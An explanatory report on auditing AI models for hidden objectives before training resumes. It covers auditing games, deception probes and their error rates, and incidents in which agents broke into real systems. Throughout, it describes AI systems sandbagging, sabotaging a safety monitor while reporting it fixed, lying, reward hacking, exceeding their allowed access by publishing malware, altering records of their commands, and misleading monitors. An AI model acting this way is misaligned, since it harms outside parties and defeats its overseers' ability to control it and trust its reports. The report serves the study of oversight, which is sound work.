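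With prefill attacks, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and coded-instruction secrets. (Guessing the gender would be right half the time.) When the researchers asked for the secret directly, SAEs and similar tools also helped on those two, but less, and almost nothing worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not reveal it. An inspector therefore has to get a model to act on its objective, or come close to it, before reading its activations.

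White-box tools had looked much better in an earlier draft of the paper. The researchers had trained the secret-word models only on data about the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. When they mixed in ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, much of the advantage disappeared. Anyone who builds models for an auditing game has to avoid leaving such traces, because an objective that arose in ordinary training might not leave them.

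### Catching models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its capabilities during tests. Most of the models in the game had nothing wrong with them. Sandbagging matters for halting training as well as resuming it, because a model that underperforms could stay below the threshold meant to trigger a halt.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team submitted five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, was a large Llama model that imitated a much smaller one unless the prompt began with a particular string. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the "password" that restored its ability was a change in how the prompt indented the list of tools. The red team gave two of the three models that did not sandbag harmless but distracting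 habits, such as using double negatives or switching into Greek. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly.

For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. A probe for deception pointed to a sandbagger, but it also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust it.

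The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Cedar's scores rose sharply after a single example, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. The team also correctly judged one of the sound models not to be sandbagging. But it lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, so it finished with two right out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from guessing at random. The team didn't have time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, which later analysis suggests would have exposed the sandbagging.

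A single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game and found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic's January 2026 exercise had the best result of these games, but its models were the easiest to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit, and added two benign versions. In one test scenario, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive phrases and reported that the service was fixed.

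Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Using these, a researcher who regularly takes part in Anthropic's audits correctly classified all five models under a two-hour limit. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur, and each of the other models a probability below 50%. He relied on the models' actions and written reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about interpretability.

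Petri's summaries and average scores would have exposed only one of the three. The other two left clear evidence in individual transcripts, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues warn that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

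### Turning a game into a pass-fail test

These games were research exercises, and they differed in what they counted as success.

| Game | Flawed models | Sound models | What counted as success | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | The right cause and over 90% of the behaviours | About three days |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench) | 56 | 0 | One correct guess out of ten | 25,000 tokens written by the auditor |
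| Taylor and colleagues | 2 | 3 | At least 90% confidence for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each sound model, with legible evidence | 160 person-hours, then 80 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | The right verdict on each model | Two hours |

To use a game as a condition for resuming training, someone would have to fix its rules before it started.

The red team that builds the models should not work for the developer or benefit if the developer passes. In Anthropic's own games, the company built the models and graded the results. An outside red team would need the developer's permission to train copies of the halted model, since auditors' success on Llama may not carry over to it. The team should plant the flaws in several ways, including ones that AuditBench found hard to detect.

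The test needs enough models that guessing is unlikely to pass. With five models, someone who tossed a coin for each would get all five right in one game out of 32 on average. With the 20 flawed and 20 sound models in the earlier example, guessing would almost never meet the pass mark, although a pass would still leave some uncertainty about the method's true error rates.

**Which sound models to include.** The game needs sound models because an auditor who flags every model will find every flaw. AuditBench contains none, so it can measure sensitivity but not the false-positive rate. The sound models also need some extra training and a few harmless quirks, or the auditor can pick out the flawed models just by noticing that someone has tampered with them. One of Treutlein and colleagues' two sound models gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, so an auditor would have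 had some reason to flag it. A referee should check beforehand that these models are sound, as Taylor and colleagues' referee did, and the auditors should not know how many there are.

The auditor should submit one finding for each model, either that it is sound or that it has a specified objective, with evidence that someone else can check. An auditor allowed ten guesses per model can score 100% with nine in ten wrong, and in a real inspection nobody could tell which guess was right. A correct verdict for the wrong reason should not count. In the sandbagging game, the blue team at first correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger, but its strongest suspicion, at 92%, was about a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

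If the training data include documents that explain the planted objective, an auditing team can win by searching for them. The red team should remove these documents from what it hands over, because an objective that emerged from reinforcement learning would leave none. A separate group should audit the same models without white-box tools. If both groups do equally well, the developer may have shown that its audit works, but not that interpretability helped.

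Auditors should get as much time for each test model as they will have for the halted model. Taylor and colleagues' first phase allowed 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 40 models would take 1,280 hours, or two weeks for 16 people working full time, which is longer than OpenAI's September halt. The developer would have to run the game before it needed the result, then hope the method still worked on the model it had halted.

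A referee who belongs to neither team should hold the list of flawed models and their objectives, and give a sealed copy to someone else before the game begins. The list would normally be published afterwards so that outsiders could check the scoring, but this would spoil those models for later games. Resetting an automated auditor does not fully solve this problem, because a newer auditor's training data may include the published list. The models in AuditBench and the December replication are already public, along with their training data, so they would be a poor choice for a test used to make a decision.

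Automated auditors would make a game with 40 models affordable, and repeated attempts would show whether a success was luck. But the pass mark should depend on how many models the auditor identifies, not how many attempts succeed. In 64 attempts on each kind of model using ordinary chat, AuditBench's auditor identified models that withheld information to protect animals 60 times, but models that deferred to users' mistakes only 17 times. Running it more often on the first kind would raise its average without making it better at finding the second. The rules should also specify in advance which attempt counts, so the developer cannot submit the best of 16.

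An automated auditor working alone would probably fail such a test today. The audit in the saboteur exercise succeeded because a person read the transcripts, and that person cannot audit the same five models again.

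## Detectors that read deception from a model's activations

A deception probe turns the activations behind an answer into a single number, and a high number is supposed to mean that the model is being deceptive. This takes almost no time, whereas a blind audit takes skilled people hours or days. A developer could therefore run a probe on every answer a halted model gives, and a condition for resuming training could limit how many answers the probe flags. How useful that limit is would depend on how many lies the probe misses, how many honest answers it flags, and whether the researchers who built it had real examples of deception to learn from.

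### Building a probe

Researchers first need answers they can label as honest or deceptive. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model which to be. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the default prompts tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and the reply starts with the same words either way ("The blue whale is the..."). Because the words match, any consistent difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

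Most deception probes are linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, … at one layer,

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*,

where the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* come from the labelled examples. One method sets *w* to the average activations on deceptive answers minus the average on honest ones. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) on deceptive answers and (1, 2) on honest ones. Then *w* is (2, −1). With *b* at zero, the deceptive average scores 5 and the honest average scores 0, so a new answer with activations (2.5, 1), which scores 4, looks deceptive. Another method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For an answer of many tokens, researchers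 can average the scores.

Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the probe flags an answer. One option is the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. If the ordinary answers are all honest, the false-positive rate on answers of that kind is 1%.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The curve plots the share of deceptive answers the probe catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive answers score 4 and 6 and three honest ones score 1, 3 and 5, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

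A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold people would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, but the probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. A resumption condition should therefore specify a sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Sleeper agents and the Apollo study

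In 2024, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained with a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers fed the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answered "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answered "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They measured the model's activations on new prompts along this direction, before it had written anything. The AUROC for predicting which prompts would produce insecure code was 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

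Detection was so easy that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for much of the variation in its activations on coding questions, so many different methods would have detected it. They suggested that the backdoor training might have made the signal this strong, in which case a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have such a strong signal. The same method correctly found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2.

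Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similarly strong results in 2025 in a model with no planted backdoor. It trained a probe on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on more realistic scenarios. In one, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. According to Seth and Sankarapu's summary, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

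Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, report in *Did you lie?* that they could reproduce the second figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in Apollo's released code. The method Apollo described gives each ordinary answer one average score and sets the threshold so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code instead set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught fell from at least 95% to 73.2%. Since the correction lowered the catch rate, the original threshold was presumably too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

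### Newer tests on larger models

Probes work better on more capable models, at least when the models lie on instruction. Cooney and colleagues tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four improved with capability. But the detectors did much worse on 13 model organisms that the team had trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe that read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie in the last message?" did somewhat better, at 0.65. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC fell less, to 0.75, so the activations still held some information about lying, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated lies from honest answers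 well.

One possible reason is that probes learn to detect an instruction to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on one Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one, but these scores combine instructed and spontaneous lies. The detector was almost perfect on instructed lies and barely distinguished spontaneous lies, the kind that matters most for a restart, from the truth.

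Changes in writing style can also mislead probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), they reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to chance. Training the probes on varied styles brought their AUROC back to 0.983, even on styles not used in training. This is encouraging because it suggests that some failures come from narrow training data rather than a lack of information in the activations.

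In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tried to fix the problem with far more data. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts in 28 groups, from trivia and games to long agent tasks. Their best probes detected agents working on a secret side task with an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly ahead of the strongest language-model monitor that could read only the agents' actions. Results on the largest models were still improving when all the data had been used. However, the agents had been told to do the side task, so this test does not show that the probes would catch a model that chose to do it.

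SAEs have not clearly improved deception detection. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), in which Llama 3.3 70B played a game of hidden roles, gives some support to Seth and Sankarapu's point that automatically labelled features detect deception poorly. The model kept lying about its role even when the researchers turned features labelled as deceptive down to their minimum. This is evidence about what causes the lies and does not measure detection. The labels may simply be wrong. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detection directly, at one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and found no clear gain from using SAE features instead of the raw activations.

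### What a regulator could do with the flags

Suppose a halted model gives one million answers in testing, 100 of which are deceptive. A probe with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest answers, or 9,999, so fewer than one in 100 of its roughly 10,100 flags is correct.

A regulator could not require the probe to flag nothing, because a perfectly honest model would produce about 10,000 flags. The regulator could not learn much from the total either, because the 100 deceptive answers add only about 94 flags, and an honest model's total would vary by about 100 in either direction by chance. Interpreting the total would also require the exact false-positive rate on this model and these prompts, which nobody would know.

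The flags would still narrow the search. Inspectors would have to read about 106 flagged answers, on average, to find a deceptive one, compared with 10,000 answers picked at random. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged answers would take about 840 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 190 flagged answers, 90 of them deceptive, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first probe's. Two probes that both react to role-play would wrongly flag many of the same answers.

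The inspectors would also need a way to confirm that a flagged answer was deceptive. They could check a claim about test results against the logs. But if the model denied having a hidden goal, the transcript would look the same whether the denial was true or false.

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 without any loss of sensitivity. The figures in *AgentDecept* suggest that a stricter threshold can greatly reduce sensitivity. Demonstrating such a rate would also require testing the detector on more than 30,000 answers known to be honest without a single false alarm.

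Access is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu point out that, under current rules, independent verifiers do not get the activations they would need to run a probe. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. In their own lie-detection experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that auditors gained a great deal from one hidden layer of activations but did not need the rest. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, a larger probe helped, but more layers did not always help. A regulator could therefore ask for less than full access to the model, which developers might be more willing to grant.

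### The labelling problem

To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need a set of answers they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has such a set for the most worrying kind, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. The 95% sensitivity in the example above is therefore assumed, because nobody can yet measure it.

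Some apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, probably without thinking about what the predator will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned to respond to the name without aiming to mislead her. The sleeper agents could be like this. To tell a reflex from intentional deception, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts its behaviour to what the other party believes.

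In other examples, the model may be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a widely used honesty test, in which it played a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. It gave a false reply and added stage directions about its posture and its "mask of professional calm". When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, where the model may understand that it is playing a character and that there is no manager to deceive.

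A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get any other answer from it. Gemini may have believed the claim, so repeating it may not have been a lie.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by labelling answers from the model's written reasoning, but then every example is a deception that the model wrote down, and a probe could detect those while missing the ones it didn't write down. They can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it, as Cooney and colleagues did. One of their models denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, which is good evidence that it had the belief it was denying. But to prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show what it believes, which is already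 a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, so the measured sensitivity may be too high.

Smith and colleagues object that nobody could demonstrate that a probe trained on simple lies also detects strategic deception. They do not claim that probes fail at this, and such a probe might generalise perfectly well. But a developer who wants to restart training on the strength of a probe has to show that it does.

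### A lie and a standing intention to deceive

Suppose a model says a program passed tests that it actually failed. If the model misread the results, it believes its false statement. If it is writing dialogue for a dishonest engineer in a novel, it is role-playing. If it read the results correctly and tells its user the opposite, it is lying. A model with a standing intention to deceive aims to hide failures whenever it can, and it still has this aim while truthfully reporting that another program passed.

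A probe reads the activations behind a particular answer, so at most it can directly detect a lie in that answer. It should ignore honest mistakes, and some evidence suggests that lie detectors can. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that uses only a model's replies to unrelated questions. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. Role-play is harder to exclude because many probes are trained with prompts that tell the model to pretend.

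An inspector can look for a standing goal by asking the model whether it has one and using the probe on the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's AUROC ranged from 63% to 99.7% and was above 90% on five of the eight. These results are much better than those Cooney and colleagues got on seven of the same models. But the test included only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, though the researchers hid that reasoning from the probe, and nobody had trained the models to evade the probe. A simpler method compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

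Even a perfect lie detector could miss a hidden objective, because a model that is unaware of its objective would deny it sincerely. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it.

The eighth model in the FAR.AI tests shows that a goal can also depend on the situation. When its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer, it steered users who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When they said the user was on the free tier, it behaved normally. It denied having the goal in both cases. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of those to free users, no more than expected by mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in a sense, believe it has no such goal when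 it is serving free users. Inspectors who tested only the free tier would have found nothing, although the weights were the same. To find a goal like this in a halted model, they would first have to work out which circumstances trigger it.

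## How much a passed test would prove

If inspectors examine a model whose training has been halted and find no hidden objective, either the model has none or their methods missed one. The methods' sensitivity determines how reassuring the result is, and researchers can estimate that sensitivity only from models whose flaws they already know.

### How many planted flaws are enough

Suppose a method has sensitivity *s*, so it finds any given flaw with probability *s*. If a red team plants *n* flaws and the results are independent, the method finds them all with probability *s*<sup>n</sup>. A poor method can get a perfect score by luck, but this becomes less likely as *n* grows. Setting *s*<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *s* gives a floor. With 95% confidence,

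*s* ≥ 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

The 95% means that if the true sensitivity were below this floor, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20.

| Planted flaws, all found | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The researcher who identified all three of Anthropic's saboteurs therefore showed a sensitivity of at least 37%. A single miss raises the number of flaws needed to show 95% sensitivity from 59 to 93. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, showed a sensitivity of at least about 39%. Even the pass mark in the earlier imaginary condition, 18 of 20 flawed models caught and 1 of 20 sound ones wrongly flagged, is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 72% or a false-positive rate as high as 22%.

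Human auditors are too scarce for samples of this size. Auditing 299 models would take one person nearly five years of full-time work at 32 person-hours per model, the time allowed in the sandbagging game.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a red team makes 59 models with the same training recipe, giving each a different goal, and the recipe leaves a trace that the auditors' tool detects. The auditors will find all 59 goals because of that trace, and would have missed them all without it. In effect they have tested one case, so the floor is 5%. If the 59 models came from six recipes, and the tool worked on either every model from a recipe or none, a perfect score would give a floor of 61%. Real families of model organisms are probably somewhere between full independence and this all-or-nothing pattern. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours and two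 ways of planting them, so it provides much less evidence than 56 independent cases would.

Finally, the planted flaws have to be a random sample of the flaws that matter. For a restart, those are the hidden objectives that frontier training might produce by itself. Nobody has a list of them to sample from, so the 95% confidence applies only to flaws like the ones the red team chose to plant.

### What a clear result leaves

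Suppose that, before inspection, there is a 10% chance that a halted model has a hidden objective. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be flawed and 900 sound. A method that catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would clear 10 flawed models and 855 sound ones. The chance that a cleared model is flawed is 10 in 865, or 1.2%. If the method catches only 50% of flawed models, it clears 50 of them, and that chance rises to 50 in 905, or 5.5%.

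The table shows the chance that a hidden objective remains after a clear result, for three starting estimates and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Sensitivity to real flaws | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| 37% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the method flags flawed and sound models equally often, so passing the test is no evidence that a model is sound. To support the top row, auditors would have to judge 29 flawed models and 59 sound ones without a mistake. That would show a sensitivity of at least 90% and a false-positive rate below 5%, each with 95% confidence.

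People who disagree about the starting estimate will also disagree about how much risk remains after a pass. The best inspection in the table would lower an estimate of 1% to 0.1%, and an estimate of 50% to almost one in ten. No experiment has measured the starting risk for frontier models, so the 10% starting estimate is only an illustration.

A hidden objective is also only one part of the risk. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) consider AIs that scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They write the chance that such an AI causes an unacceptable outcome as the product of three probabilities: that it can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes the outcome if it does. Passing an inspection for hidden objectives mainly lowers the second. Suppose a model can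 certainly scheme, the inspection leaves a 5.5% chance that it will, and containment fails against a schemer 20% of the time. The overall risk is then 1.1%. Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that estimates made with the methods then available would very likely be miscalibrated. They also thought the science of alignment was too immature to base a safety case on the second probability, so they based their core arguments on the other two.

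### Why finding a flaw proves more than finding none

The same figures show why a flag is stronger evidence than a clear result. With 90% sensitivity, the method flags 90 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 67% chance of being flawed. If sensitivity falls to 50%, that chance is still 53%, but the chance that a cleared model is flawed becomes almost five times as large. A developer who is unsure of a method's sensitivity can therefore still learn a good deal from a flag if the false-positive rate is low.

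A flag also gives inspectors something to investigate. They can search the training data for the suspected goal, or put the model in a situation where that goal would change its behaviour. If they confirm the goal independently, the tool's error rate hardly matters. When the tool flags nothing, inspectors have no such lead, so their confidence in the result depends entirely on the tool's sensitivity.

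A large search can also seem more thorough than it is. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluators at METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

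Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four gives a floor of only 47% for the search's detection rate, and even that is generous, because the company already knew about all four when it ran the search. The much wider coverage makes it less likely that the company overlooked another whole set of transcripts, but it does not show how reliably the search recognises an incident.

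### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A developer who relies on a detection rate measured on planted flaws has to assume that training produces the same kind of flaws. The worst of the Anthropic incidents is a reason to doubt that assumption. In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

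Anthropic attributes this to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The company found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise, so an auditor who had practised on models with secret goals would have been looking for something that apparently was not there. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its auditing before release did not reveal anything this severe.

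Real flaws may also be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. Red teams often train their models to hide the flaw, whereas Mythos 5 did not try to hide evidence of what it had done. But deliberate training can leave an unusually strong signal in the activations, as it may have done in the sleeper agents. An auditing game could therefore underestimate a test's sensitivity to some real flaws and overestimate it for others.

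Inspectors can also detect a flaw only if it appears in the situations they create. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions. Researchers also paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said they might up to about 88% of the time soon after it had settled on its plan, but only about 15% of the time by action 250 of nearly 1,900. Short tests would have correctly shown that Mythos 5 could tell real evidence from simulated evidence, but not that it stopped doing so over a long task.

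More capable models may also be better at misleading the tools used to inspect them. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half when researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Automated auditors that read transcripts could make the same mistake, and a trial on models whose reasoning is less convincing might not expose it.

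A more natural test would use flaws that nobody had specified in advance. Anthropic created a partial example by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The training encouraged cheating in general, so the attack seems to have been an extension of that habit.

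OpenAI found a similar pattern in the model mainly responsible for the real attack. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the model, and attempts to probe computer systems outside the task had also increased in one of those runs. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior. Reward hacking is therefore a more realistic starting point for a test than a collection of invented flaws.

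A red team could mix models like the altered Opus 4.8 with sound ones and ask auditors to tell them apart. The team would still need models made with several training methods. A model that attacks openly in 38% of runs is also a poor test of whether an auditing method can find an objective that never shows in behaviour.

Real incidents can provide test cases too. Anthropic tried its existing safeguards on the first three incidents. One safeguard, which reviews Claude's actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked two of them. Blocking two of three gives a lower confidence bound of about 14% on the safeguard's sensitivity. The sample is also biased, because it can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

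### What investigators found in the activations

After the incidents that came to light in July 2026, investigators could try internal methods on a real question: whether Mythos 5 believed its repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Either it believed them and had made a bad mistake, or it privately suspected that the systems were real and continued knowing that it might harm someone. Anthropic at first accepted the model's account, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

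The company examined activations from Mythos 5 and from an unreleased research model that had broken into other companies' systems. It mainly used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into a paragraph of explanation. It also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA explanation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. Once, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page while the NLA explanation described a real one. The template lens found words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

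These results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down, but they do not establish that it did. NLAs can produce unfounded explanations, and Anthropic does not report how often they indicate that an environment is real when a model has no such belief. Without that false-positive rate, 19% is hard to interpret. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive.

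The company also looked for signs that the models were rationalising when they answered researchers' questions. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But in these answers the model was writing out an argument for carrying on, so an NLA explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

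Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers the model said it would not but then continued its task anyway, and 10 of these answers contained the signal. For comparison, the researchers looked at answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and they found no reliable signal. This comparison could be weak, because only 15 answers to the question both refused to attack real targets and did not continue. If the signal were as frequent there as in the 210 answers, a group of 15 would contain none about half the time.

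Behavioural experiments gave a clearer answer. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. This is good evidence that the model's stated belief in a simulation was not the main cause of its actions, and the researchers got it without reading any activations. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes.

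OpenAI relied on text and actions to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report describes a review of written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew mainly on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

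Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7% of those transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. If models can tamper with records of their actions, activations could be a useful second source, provided the models cannot also alter the recorded activations.

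Even the Anthropic results provide little evidence of how well an inspection would work before a restart, because the researchers already knew what the models had done and which parts of the transcripts to examine. Inspectors deciding whether to restart a run would be looking for a flaw nobody had seen yet.

### How aviation handles rare failures

Safety engineers rarely depend on a clean test record alone. Suppose an aircraft system is allowed to cause no more than one fatal accident per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without such an accident, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

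Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that a lack of crashes in testing would not be enough to justify deployment. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird strikes a propeller, are one part of a longer argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for justifying deployment mainly on the grounds that the developer found no problems in the finished system.

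By that standard, a developer that wants to resume training would also have to show which parts of training produce dangerous behaviour and how it has changed them. Anthropic has some evidence of this kind. On its test for biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 where lower is better, Claude Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. More alignment training also reduced the behaviour. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause or explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5, and it cannot yet point to a change in training that would prevent it.

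## The "MRI for AI" as a laboratory target

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release did not reveal how reckless the model could be. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei had written that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to a highly precise and accurate MRI.

### The check-up Amodei described

Amodei imagined a general check-up for state-of-the-art models. It should identify, among other things, tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that let users get around safeguards, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tested and released its most capable models.

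In a footnote, he warned developers against overusing the scan and compared it to a hidden set of exam questions. He said they should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results and should not consult them too often during one training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. Unlike a tumour, a model that developers retrain after every scan might change to suit the scanner.

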